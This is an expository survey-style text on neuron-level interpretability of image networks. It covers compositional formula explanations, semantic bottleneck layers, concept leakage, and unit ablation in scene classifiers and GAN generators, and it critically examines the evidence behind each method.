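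### Searching for a formula

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, combined labels instead of units. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, using 1,105 concepts from ADE20K. Each unit's mask again consisted of its top 0.5 per cent of activations. They made each formula's mask by applying AND, OR and NOT to the concept labels at each pixel.

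Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, including 80 of the 200 pixels labelled "water" and 10 of another 30 labelled "river". Of these 230 labelled pixels, 120 are blue, and the unit is active on only 5 of the blue ones.

| Formula | Pixels covered | Shared with the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 200 | 80 | 80/220 = 0.36 |
| water OR river | 230 | 90 | 90/240 = 0.38 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 110 | 85 | 85/125 = 0.68 |

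The numbers are invented, but Mu and Andreas found this formula for a real unit. Adding "river" barely helps, while excluding blue removes most of the pixels where the unit is inactive.

With 1,105 concepts and three ways to attach each new one (AND, OR, AND NOT), there are about 12 billion ways to build a formula of three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore use a beam search. They score each concept alone and keep the ten with the highest IoU. They then extend each of these with every other concept in all three ways, keep the ten best results, and repeat until the formula reaches its maximum length. For three concepts this takes about 67,000 comparisons. But the search can miss the best formula if that formula begins with a concept that scores poorly alone.

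The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten concepts, an increase of 68 per cent, and formulas longer than that added little. One unit that Network Dissection labels "bullring" responds to sports grounds in general. Its formula includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, excludes football fields, and raises the IoU from 0.05 to 0.17.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69 per cent responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. For 28 units, the words in the formula had no obvious connection but the image regions looked alike. The unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seemed to detect vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. Formulas can help reveal concepts missing from the vocabulary, but a person has to guess the concept without masks to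 check the guess against.

### What a longer formula can fit by chance

A higher maximum length can't lower the best possible IoU, because the shorter formulas remain available. Some of the increase would therefore occur even if the extra concepts meant nothing. How easily a concept gets into a formula follows from a way of writing the score in La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*:

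IoU = I / (N + E)

N is the number of pixels where the unit is active, I is how many of these the formula covers, and E is how many other pixels it covers. Suppose adding a concept with OR brings in i new active pixels and e new inactive ones. The IoU rises whenever (I + i)/(N + E + e) is greater than I/(N + E), which simplifies to

i/e > IoU

The lower the current score, the easier it is for another concept to improve it. At the average starting IoU of 0.059, a new concept needs only 6 pixels where the unit is active for every 100 where it is inactive. This is still about eleven times the ratio expected if the unit were active at random. But the search covers over a thousand concepts, some of which occur in only a few images, and such a concept can easily reach this ratio if the unit happens to be active in two or three of those images.

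Mu and Andreas choose each formula for its IoU and then report that same IoU, so their averages include whatever the search gained by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the result for the sports-ground unit, whose score more than tripled and whose concepts clearly belong together, but it is much more likely to explain a gain of a thousandth from adding an unrelated eighth or ninth concept.

The same caution applies to their finding that longer formulas reveal how specialised units are. The share of labels assigned to only one unit rose from 42 per cent with one concept per unit to 97 per cent with three. But with billions of formulas available, two units would rarely get the same one even if the formulas were partly noise.

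### Images altered to exploit a formula

Mu and Andreas also tested whether their formulas could predict the network's mistakes. The layer they studied feeds almost directly into the output, so each unit has a known weight for each scene class. They looked for units with a large weight for a class but a formula that seemed irrelevant to it, then edited images by hand to exploit the mismatch.

For example, the unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole". Colouring the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole changed the prediction to "grotto". Another unit contributes to "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room".

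These tests go further than a match with labels because the formula led to a correct prediction about the network's output. But editing the image affects many units at once, so the tests don't show that the unit the formula describes caused the new prediction. The blue water also changed the predictions of several other networks, which Mu and Andreas attribute to a bias in the training data. The igloo changed the prediction of only the network they had studied, as one would expect if that network's units were responsible. Both are individual cases that they constructed by hand.

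*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, criticises Mu and Andreas for not validating whether their explanations are grounded in the model. The edited images partly answer this criticism. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

### Lower activation ranges

The methods above describe only a unit's top 0.5 per cent of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, used a clustering algorithm to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a three-concept formula for each range. To shorten the search, they estimated each formula's highest possible score from the sizes and positions of the masks and skipped formulas for which it was too low. This reduced the search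 time per unit from over an hour to less than two minutes.

They also masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed. The results for a ResNet-18 trained on scenes were:

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Units with an uninformative formula | Predictions changed by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
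| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The lowest range has by far the highest IoU and the least informative formulas. These are mostly lists of common colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of formula from untrained networks. A range that covers much of each image overlaps heavily with any formula that does the same. An IoU of 0.27 in the lowest range can therefore come from coverage alone, while 0.09 in the highest range may reflect a real match.

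Masking the lowest range still changed nearly a tenth of the predictions, so activations can matter even when their formula is uninformative. Masking only the top 0.5 per cent of activations changed 12.9 per cent of predictions, almost as many as masking the whole highest range. The strict threshold thus seems to capture most of the highest range's effect, but it leaves out the middle ranges, whose effect is about as large. These tests show that the network uses the activations in a range, but they don't show that the formula describes what it uses them for.

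When La Rosa and colleagues considered all five ranges, they judged that about 85 per cent of units responded to unrelated concepts, compared with the 31 per cent Mu and Andreas found in the top range. One unit had formulas involving windmills, closets and amusement parks. Some increase was inevitable, because five formulas give more chances for an unrelated concept to appear than one does. La Rosa and colleagues also describe the judgement as subjective.

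They also used a measure that the search does not optimise. They hid every pixel in an image that the formula did not cover and compared the unit's activations before and after. The similarity was 0.62 for single labels and 0.57 for three-concept formulas, with large variation between units, although the formulas had the higher IoU (0.08 against 0.05). The comparison somewhat favours single labels, because most of them were scenes, which cover the whole image, so nothing was hidden. But it provides no evidence that the extra concepts bring the formula closer to what activates the unit.

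### Finding the best possible formula

La Rosa and Gilpin examined how much beam search misses. Their algorithm computes an upper limit on the IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and discards the partial formula if this limit is below a score that another partial formula is certain to reach. Since the limit is never too low, the algorithm can't discard the best formula. Pixels with only one label make the limit tighter, because the algorithm can calculate their contribution to a longer formula exactly from simple counts.

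With Broden's labels and formulas of three concepts, beam search missed the best formula for 9 per cent of units in a ResNet-18, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in a DenseNet-161. Where the two searches disagreed, the new search raised the average IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet. It takes about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as an ordinary beam search, while a guided beam search takes two minutes.

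No formula of this length scores higher with these labels, so the search did not cause the low scores in the earlier studies. This guarantee doesn't rule out chance matches, however, because the formula that fits the labelled pixels best also benefits most from coincidences in them.

Another limit is that two different formulas can fit the labelled images equally well. In one of their examples, beam search described a unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which does not exclude them. The dataset has no images of ball pits in dining rooms, so the two formulas have the same IoU, and only new images could show which is right.

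### Replacing the human labels

*CoSy* (2024) notes that compositional explanations need datasets with segmentation masks. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) generate the masks with CAT-Seg, a segmentation model that accepts class names as text. The user writes a list of concepts, and CAT-Seg marks where each one appears.

On ADE20K, which has human masks for comparison, the average IoU for a scene classifier's highest activation range was 0.079 with machine-made masks and 0.070 with human ones. Although these averages were similar, the explanations were quite different, and the two sets of formulas shared only 56 per cent of their concepts in that range. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player", while others came from errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

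The method is most useful where no suitable human masks exist. La Rosa and Gilpin compared two sets of formulas for a bird-species classifier, one based on bird photographs with machine-made masks and the other on ADE20K's human masks. The ADE20K formulas included "pool table" (IoU 0.33), although the network was trained only on birds. In a study with 100 participants, the formulas from bird photographs scored 4.30 out of 5 for relevance to the task, and those from ADE20K scored 1.51. The scores for how well the concepts matched the highlighted regions were much closer, at 3.32 and 3.17.

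Users can also add concepts after looking at a unit's activations. One unit was labelled "trade name" until the researchers added "shop" and "shop window", which raised its IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that this keeps the explanation faithful, because the search only uses a new concept if it improves the match. But a concept chosen after looking at the same images is more likely to match them by chance, so the improved score should be checked on other images.

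Machine-made masks also lack the independence of human labels. If the segmentation model and the classifier both confuse tanks with arcade machines, the unit's activity will overlap with the mask, and the shared mistake will raise the IoU.

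## A street-scene segmentation network with named channels

The methods described so far look for names for a network's units after training. In *Semantic Bottlenecks*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) choose the names first. They insert a narrow layer, called the semantic bottleneck, into a street-scene segmentation network and train each channel in that layer to detect one concept, such as "car wheel" or "glass". The later layers receive only this layer's output. If the method works, a researcher can investigate why the network labelled a pixel "car" by looking at 70 named values instead of a thousand or more unnamed ones.

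Losch and colleagues chose street scenes because segmenting them is difficult, usually takes a large network, and matters for self-driving cars. The task also suits the method because street objects have parts and materials that people can label at the same pixels, such as "car window" and "glass". In the first version of the method, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (*Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, 2019) left out concepts at the level of the output classes, such as whole cars, because a bottleneck made of those would only move the segmentation task to an earlier layer.

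### The supervised and the unsupervised bottleneck

The supervised version uses Broden+, an extension of Broden. Losch and colleagues picked 59 parts and 11 materials by hand from the 377 part and material concepts in Broden+. The bottleneck computes 70 weighted sums of the layer's activations at each image position. The researchers first froze the original network and trained only the bottleneck on Broden+, with one loss for parts and another for materials, so that a pixel could have both. They then froze the bottleneck and retrained all later layers on Cityscapes.

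The unsupervised version needs no concept labels. It passes its weighted sums x_k through a softmax with a temperature T:

a_k = exp(x_k/T) / Σ_j exp(x_j/T)

The results are positive and add up to 1. If two channels have the sums 2 and 1, the softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1, but more than 0.9999 and almost 0 at T = 0.1. Losch and colleagues lower T from 1 to 0.01 during training. Afterwards they set the largest value to 1 and all others to 0 (a one-hot output). They often use two or more of these bottlenecks side by side, each with one active channel per position.

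They tested both versions in two networks, PSPNet and MS-OCRNet. The table gives the mIoU on Cityscapes. The unsupervised version was tested at several sizes, and the table shows its best result.

| Network and location | Channels in the ordinary layer | mIoU without bottleneck | mIoU with 70 supervised channels | mIoU with one-hot channels (number in use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, stage 3 | 512 | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.3 (60) |
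| PSPNet, stage 4 | 1,024 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 75.5 (14) |
| PSPNet, pyramid module | 4,096 | 77.6 | 74.7 | 77.5 (40) |
| MS-OCRNet, stage 3 | 512 | 79.6 | 78.2 | 77.4 (48) |
| MS-OCRNet, stage 4 | 1,024 | 79.6 | 77.8 | 77.5 (11) |
| MS-OCRNet, stage 5 | 2,048 | 79.6 | 77.3 | 78.0 (23) |

The supervised bottleneck costs between 0.2 and 2.9 points, which is little for such a large cut in channels.

### The AUiC score

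Losch and colleagues introduced the area under the inspectability curve (AUiC) to measure how well channels match concepts. Network Dissection uses a fixed threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of activations should exceed, but this fails for one-hot channels. If a channel has the value 1 at more than 0.5 per cent of positions, the threshold is also 1, no value exceeds it, and the channel's mask is empty. With its default settings, Network Dissection matched only 4 of 25 one-hot channels to a concept, while AUiC's matching step matched 20.

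The calculation has four steps:

1. For a channel, a concept and a threshold θ, count the positions above θ as active. Compute the IoU of the active region with the concept's mask, and the IoU of the inactive region with everything outside the mask. The average of the two is the match score. (Losch and colleagues call it mIoU, but it is not the segmentation score in the table above.)
2. Try many thresholds and keep the one with the highest match score for this channel and concept.
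3. Give the channel the concept with the highest match score, s.
4. For every cut-off ξ between 0.5 and 1, find the share of channels with s ≥ ξ. AUiC is twice the area under this curve:

AUiC = 2 ∫ (share of channels with s ≥ ξ) dξ, from ξ = 0.5 to 1

The integral starts at 0.5 because a channel that is always or never active has an s below that. It simplifies to an average over channels, where each channel contributes 2s − 1, or 0 if s is below 0.5. The wheel detector in the first section, with 60 shared pixels and a union of 120, had an IoU of 0.5. In an image of 1,000 pixels, the IoU for the rest of the image is 880/940 = 0.94, so s is 0.72 and the detector contributes 0.44 to the AUiC average. For a rare concept, the IoU for the rest of the image is close to 1, so the contribution is close to the ordinary IoU.

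Losch and colleagues average the two IoUs into a match score so that large concepts have no advantage. As evidence, they report that a channel trained on hair matched "torso" best by plain IoU (0.07), but "person" (0.57) and "hair" (0.55) best by match score. However, a match score of 0.55 for hair requires a plain IoU of at least about 0.1, since the other IoU can't exceed 1. At the same threshold, hair would therefore have beaten torso by plain IoU too. The two results must also differ in their thresholds or in how they average over images, so the example doesn't show the effect of averaging the two IoUs.

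AUiC is low in ordinary layers. On Broden's labels it was below 0.05, and the supervised bottleneck raised it to as much as 0.2 in late layers. In an earlier test on PSPNet, with street-scene parts labelled in only 11 images, Losch and colleagues found that AUiC rose from under 0.1 to over 0.3. The unsupervised bottleneck did best on the 19 Cityscapes classes, where AUiC rose from about 0.05 to nearly 0.6 at stage 4 and from 0.1 to 0.6 in later layers. At stage 3, only the supervised bottleneck improved AUiC.

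These are large relative gains, but at an AUiC of 0.2 the average channel still overlaps its best concept only loosely. Part of the gain also comes from having fewer channels. If 50 of 1,000 channels contribute 0.6 each and the rest contribute nothing, AUiC is 0.03. Deleting the other 950 would raise it to 0.6 without improving any channel.

The high score of the one-hot channels is also less informative than it looks, because these channels match the network's own output classes. They make the layer easy to interpret, but researchers can learn little from them about how the network uses wheels and windows to label pixels as "car".

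### Removing the evidence for a class

AUiC measures only alignment, but in their 2019 experiments Losch and colleagues used ablation to test whether the network relies on the named channels. They set all positive values in the channels related to a class to zero, then measured the IoU of each class on the Cityscapes validation images.

| Channels set to zero | Class measured | IoU before | IoU after, bottleneck at stage 4 | IoU after, bottleneck at pyramid module |
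|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Building | 91.4 | 0.0 | 25.5 |
| Car | Car | 93.9 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| Motorbike | Motorbike | 63.2 | 8.9 | 22.4 |
| Bicycle | Bicycle | 74.1 | 7.7 | 39.1 |

This is good evidence that the network relies on these channels, and mostly for the right classes. Removing the car channels at stage 4 lowered the IoU for buildings by only one point. But it cut the IoU for trucks from 81.1 to 5.6, so the network evidently uses "car" parts to recognise trucks. At the pyramid module, removing all positive car evidence still left a quarter of the IoU for cars. The remaining information must come from other channels or from the negative values, which the researchers left in place.

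They also used the channels to explain mistakes. In one group of errors, the network labelled construction beacons as people with over 90 per cent confidence. The "skin" channel there was more than four standard deviations above its average, probably because of the beacons' colour, and "foot" was typically high as well. A person could not have guessed this from the output alone. However, the group comes from only three images, and high activity doesn't prove that a channel influenced the label. Lowering the "skin" channel and checking whether the label changes would test this directly.

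### The objection about the decoder

Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, object that a highly non-linear decoder connects the bottleneck to the output. With the bottleneck at stage 4, the named values pass through stage 5, the pyramid module and the classifier. The ablation shows that the car channels matter for "car", but it doesn't show how wheel, window and metal combine, or whether a wheel counts differently next to a handlebar.

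A purely linear decoder would solve this, because each concept would add a fixed amount per unit of activity. But then a concept would always count the same, whatever else is in the image. Marcos and colleagues therefore use two simple steps. Starting from attribute values a_j between 0 and 1, they compute groups

z_i = Π_j a_j^(G_ij)

where the weights G_ij of a group are non-negative and add up to 1. The product works like a soft AND. If a group gives "climbing" and "snow" a weight of 0.5 each, values of 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.9, while 0.9 and 0.04 give only 0.19. The output is then a weighted sum of the few groups that contribute most.

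The test used photographs of Great Britain that people had rated for scenic beauty, with 102 attributes in the bottleneck. Only 27 attributes and 9 groups mattered much, so the whole decoder fits in one diagram. With five groups per image, the rank correlation with human ratings (Kendall's τ) was 0.609, compared with 0.645 for an ordinary network.

The objection is right about the Cityscapes network, and the alternative makes the last steps readable. However, the alternative predicts one number per photograph, and labelling every pixel with one of 19 classes may need a more complex decoder. Moving the bottleneck closer to the output would also simplify the decoder, but in PSPNet the supervised version lost the most accuracy there.

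Without end-to-end fine-tuning on the beauty ratings, Kendall's τ was only 0.468, and it is unclear why fine-tuning helped. It may have adapted the attribute detectors to British landscapes, or it may have given the attributes information about beauty that their names don't cover.

### Information that the names leave out

Researchers call such extra information leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines task leakage with mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the true concept label, Ĉ the channel's value and Y the correct output, there is task leakage when

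I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

A "glass" channel leaks if its exact value distinguishes roads from pavements where there is no glass. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes how training often adds such information to the concept values because it improves accuracy on the task. Losch and colleagues rule out this source of leakage in the supervised version by freezing the bottleneck before they train on its output. But each channel is still a weighted sum of activations from a network already trained on Cityscapes, and the sum varies with the image even where the concept is absent.

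Several results from Losch and colleagues suggest that the later layers use this variation. A softmax squeezes the values of absent concepts towards zero, and when they added one to the supervised bottleneck at the pyramid module, the mIoU fell from 74.7 to 43.0. Part of this drop could come from harder training. They also measured how much a channel's match depends on the threshold, using a stability score that is close to 1 if the match holds at nearly every threshold. The score was about 0.94 for one-hot channels but at most 0.10 for supervised ones, hardly better than in ordinary layers. So a supervised channel can match "wheel" at its best threshold and respond to other things at lower values.

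In the most telling result, from 2019, Losch and colleagues compared bottlenecks built from concepts relevant to street scenes with bottlenecks built from concepts they considered irrelevant. Relevant concepts gave better pixel accuracy in small sets, but with 86 concepts the difference was negligible. The researchers suggest that a set this large contains more concepts than the task needs, but leakage is at least as plausible an explanation. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes nearly the same procedure as a test for leakage, which keeps only the irrelevant concepts and measures how much accuracy remains. However, some "irrelevant" concepts may look like things on a street, and pixel accuracy depends mostly on large classes such as road.

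Traffic signs provide similar evidence. They are one of the 19 classes, but none of the 70 concepts is a part of a sign. Losing an average class completely would lower the mIoU by about 4 points, yet the supervised bottleneck at stage 4 lowered PSPNet's by only 0.2. The network must still recognise most signs, using channels with other names. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary in such cases, because an incomplete set of concepts can't otherwise support accurate predictions. That is a reasonable defence of the accuracy, but it implies that the names don't fully explain the output.

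*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) raised the mIoU of its object maps on ImageNet from 57.1 to 60.2, but notes that accurate segmentation isn't enough to make a bottleneck reliable.

### Concept-SAE

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents the unnamed information separately from the named concepts. Its model uses a layer's activations to predict a score for whether each chosen concept is present and a map of where it is. A decoder multiplies each concept's score and map and reconstructs the activations from the results. A separate set of 36 "free tokens", which work like an ordinary SAE, then learns to reconstruct what is left over. The training labels come from two models, one that judges whether a concept is present and another that draws its mask.

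To test localisation, Ding and colleagues trained the model on facial concepts only and divided the reconstruction error in the background by the error on the face. The ratio was 1.40 to 1.47 in three layers of a ResNet-18, compared with about 1.0 for an earlier method whose training used no masks. The concept part therefore represents faces better than backgrounds, but the ratio can't show whether the "beard" map covers the beard or the whole face.

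Ding and colleagues also edited the scores. For men whom the classifier had labelled as women, they set "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1, rebuilt the activations and passed them on through the network. This corrected many of the predictions, which shows that the edited activations influence the output. Making equally large changes to unrelated concepts would show whether the effect is specific to these two concepts.

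Ding and colleagues describe the named and free parts as orthogonal, but their training loss has no term that enforces this. The free tokens learn whatever the named part fails to reconstruct. If that includes some of the beard, setting the "beard" score to zero will not remove the beard completely. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the machine-made labels can lead to wrong interpretations, and that masks work better for objects with a clear location than for textures or abstract concepts.

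## Switching units off in scene classifiers and image generators

Most of the studies above measure where a unit is active. Two later studies from the group behind Network Dissection test what a unit does by changing its value and measuring the effect on the output. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) switched units off and on in image generators. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) did the same and also removed units from a scene classifier. In both studies, a segmentation network rather than human annotators supplied the masks, so the results depend partly on how well that network labels pixels.

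### Removing units from a scene classifier

The classifier is VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It classifies 53.3 per cent of held-out photographs correctly, compared with 0.27 per cent for guessing. Bau and colleagues first labelled the 512 units of the network's last convolutional layer by IoU, much as in Network Dissection, and found detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. A low IoU doesn't rule out a useful detector. One unit matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, but a threshold on its highest activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes with 85.6 per cent accuracy.

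To rank the units for a class such as "ski resort", the researchers set one unit at a time to zero at every position, without retraining the network. They measured how well the network still told ski resorts from all other scenes. This test gives ski resorts and other scenes equal weight, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The unit whose removal reduced accuracy the most ranked first. The researchers ranked the units using training photographs and ran the final test on held-out ones.

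The four most important units for ski resorts match snow, mountains, houses and trees. The concept labels played no part in the ranking, so it is informative that they fit the class. The researchers then removed whole groups of units:

| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
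| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The result for ski resorts is typical of the 365 classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowers its accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 units lowers it by 3.6 points.

The two-way score understates the effect. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4 per cent means it recognises about 63 per cent of ski resorts, and 53.5 per cent means it recognises about 7 per cent. Losing that many ski resorts would lower accuracy over all classes by only 0.15 points. The actual drop was 0.7 points, so the 20 units must matter for some other scenes too. This fits another of the paper's findings, that units important to many classes match concepts better than those important to one class or none.

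The experiment shows that the classifier relies on the "snow" unit, but not that it relies on the unit's response to snow. Setting the unit to zero everywhere also removes its activity outside the snow masks, and with IoU scores this low, much of its activity may be there. Setting the unit to zero only inside the masks in one run, and only outside them in another, would show how much the classifier relies on each part.

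The researchers also studied adversarial attacks, which change an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. When an attack turned "ski resort" into "bedroom", the snow, mountain, house and tree units became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas became more active where the image showed none. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those important to the old or the new class. This is further evidence that these units drive the output, but it also shows that a "bed" unit can be active when the image contains no bed.

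### Switching units off and on in a generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator, which turns a random vector into an image. During training, a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, each trained on unlabelled photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms.

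In a generator, a unit is active before the image exists, so a "tree" unit helps produce trees rather than detect them. A layer's activations must contain all the information about the trees in the image, since the later layers produce the image from those activations. The researchers wanted to know whether a small set of units controls the trees.

Human labels are impractical for this test because every generated image is new, every intervention produces another version of it, and one measurement can take 10,000 images. The researchers therefore labeled the images with a segmentation network trained on ADE20K. The 2020 study used the same network to label the classifier's photographs, which came with a scene name but no masks.

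The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate images, segment them and compute the IoU of every unit with every class. For each unit and class, the researchers chose the threshold at which the active region is most informative about the mask. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables varied in colour, shape and viewpoint.
2. Choose 20 units for the class. A unit that matches trees may not produce them, so the researchers gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to switch it off or on. They started from the IoU scores, adjusted the weights to maximise the effect on tree pixels, with a penalty on large weights, and kept the 20 highest.
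3. Switch the units off by setting them to zero, or on by setting each to its average value at positions where the class appears.
4. Segment the altered images and compute the average causal effect:

δ = (s_on − s_off) / s

Here s is the average share of pixels that the segmentation network labels "tree" in the original images, and s_on and s_off are the shares after switching the units on and off. If trees originally cover 10 per cent of the pixels, 4 per cent with the units off and 16 per cent with them on, δ is (0.16 − 0.04)/0.10 = 1.2.

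In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues skipped the optimisation and took the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees in a generator of church images. Switching them off removed 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels. Buildings stayed in place, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Units chosen only for where they are active therefore influence what the generator draws there. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also contribute to trees.

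### Where removal and insertion fail

In a conference-room generator, switching off 20 units for each object class removed most people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned which objects are optional, since a conference room needs chairs and nearly every bedroom has a window. Alternatively, 20 units may be too few for some objects, since 65 units in one layer of their living-room generator matched sofas.

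Insertion depends even more on the scene. The researchers switched on 20 door units at a single position in a church image. A door appeared if the position was on a building, especially where there was already a window, and its size, angle and style suited the wall. Usually nothing appeared in the sky or on a tree. Some successful insertions only enlarged an existing door.

To see where the signal is lost, the researchers traced the effect of changing the door units through the later layers. The same change had a larger effect on the last layers near a building than near trees or sky. They interpret this as a relationship between objects that the generator enforces, but they leave open how the later layers suppress the door. The generator may contain something like a rule against doors in the sky, or it may need building activations to draw a door at all, in which case there is nothing to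 suppress. Either way, the door units alone are not enough to produce a door.

### Errors in the machine-made labels

On real photographs, the segmentation network reached an mIoU of 23.4 per cent on objects, 28.8 per cent on parts and 54.2 per cent on materials. At an IoU of 23.4 per cent, if precision and recall are equal, the network finds 38 per cent of a class's pixels, and 62 per cent of the pixels it gives that label belong to something else. Because mIoU counts rare and common classes equally, the network probably labels common classes such as trees and buildings better than this, but it may label small or rare objects worse.

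How much this matters depends on whether the errors stay the same when the researchers switch units off. Let t be the true share of tree pixels, r the share of these that the segmentation network finds, and f the share of other pixels that it wrongly labels "tree". The measured share is

m = r·t + f·(1 − t)

If the segmentation network never labels other pixels as tree (f = 0), the fraction of true tree pixels it finds, r, cancels out of the percentage of tree pixels removed. The percentage is right even if the network misses half of all tree pixels both before and after the units are switched off. False tree pixels make the effect look smaller. With r = 0.8 and f = 0.02, a true fall from 10 to 4 per cent of all pixels (a loss of 60 per cent) is measured as a fall from 9.8 to 5.1 per cent, a loss of only 48 per cent.

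The measured loss of trees can be seriously wrong if switching units off makes the trees look odd. Suppose all the trees remain, but r, the fraction of tree pixels that the segmentation network recognises, falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If the network labels no other pixels as tree, the measured loss would be 50 per cent, although no tree has gone. The published example images show trees disappearing, but the pixel counts alone can't exclude this error.

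The segmentation network mislabels poor images. An older kind of GAN produced distorted bedrooms, and some of its units received the labels "sky", "ground" and "building". Bau and colleagues filtered out such units with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in the statistics of their activations in a standard classifier. They compared the images that activated each unit most with real photographs and ignored units with an FID of 55 or more. This removed many absurd labels, but the filter can't detect a wrong label on a realistic image.

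The researchers also had people check the labels of all 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator. Between five and nine people described each unit after seeing its most active regions. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The method gave 154 of these 201 units a label with an IoU above 0.05, and 104 of these labels matched the word people had used. Most of the other labels were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". In a second round, most raters accepted the label for 149 of the 154 units.

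The five rejected labels may not be mistakes. Raters saw only the top 20 images for each unit, while the method used 1,000. One unit was active mostly on sofas in the top images but mostly on ceilings in the larger set. Some of the 47 units without a confident label were active on things the segmentation network has no label for, such as the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture.

This human check, like the one in Network Dissection, covers only units that people can describe. It also tests the units' names rather than the counts of tree or door pixels in altered images.

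Machine-made masks can change the matching scores too. In one comparison by La Rosa and Gilpin, the average IoU of units with their best formulas was 0.08 with human masks and between 0.19 and 0.27 with masks from five segmentation models. The units were the same in each case, so a higher score doesn't mean they are more interpretable.

### What switching a unit off can prove

If switching off a unit changes the output, the network depends on the unit's value in some way, but the size of the change depends on what replaces that value. Suppose a unit has the value 6 on snow and 5 everywhere else. Setting it to zero mostly removes the constant 5, which carries no information about snow. The later layers may never have received a value near zero from this unit during training, so the output may change only because their input is unnatural. Setting the unit to its average would remove the information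 about snow and keep the constant.

Damage of this kind should affect many outputs at once. In the classifier, removing the 20 units most important for ski resorts barely changed the accuracy over all classes, which suggests that the effect is specific. The generator study has a more direct control. Bau and colleagues inspected each unit's top images by hand and picked 20 units that seemed to cause visible flaws. Switching these off lowered the FID between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14, and raters preferred the new images to the originals in 72.4 per cent of comparisons. Switching off 20 random units left the FID at 43.17 and the preference at 49.9 per cent. Zeroing 20 of 512 units therefore doesn't noticeably harm the images by itself, at least in that generator.

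A small effect is also hard to interpret, because other units may do the same job. In a kitchen generator, one unit's activity predicted with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether the image would contain a large window, but the unit was inactive in many images with large windows. Switching it off would leave those windows in place, even if it helps draw windows in other images.

### Features of diffusion models

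Most research on image generators now concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, usually guided by a text prompt. Researchers can also add noise to a real photograph and run the model on that, which lets them use human labels. Zhang, Yunis and Maire (2023) did this with Stable Diffusion in *Deciphering 'What' and 'Where' Visual Pathways from Spectral Clustering*. In the model's attention layers, the match between one position's "query" vector and another's "key" vector determines how much of the other's "value" vector the first takes in. Grouping positions by their value vectors gave an mIoU of 25.4 on COCO-Stuff, against 12.4 for queries and keys. When the researchers split each class into objects on the left and objects on the right, queries and keys did better, with 10.1 against 5.1. They conclude that values encode what something is and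 that queries and keys encode where it is, but they did not test this by changing the vectors. *ConceptAttention* (2025), which also used real photographs, found that the features of a newer type of diffusion model segment best at intermediate noise levels.

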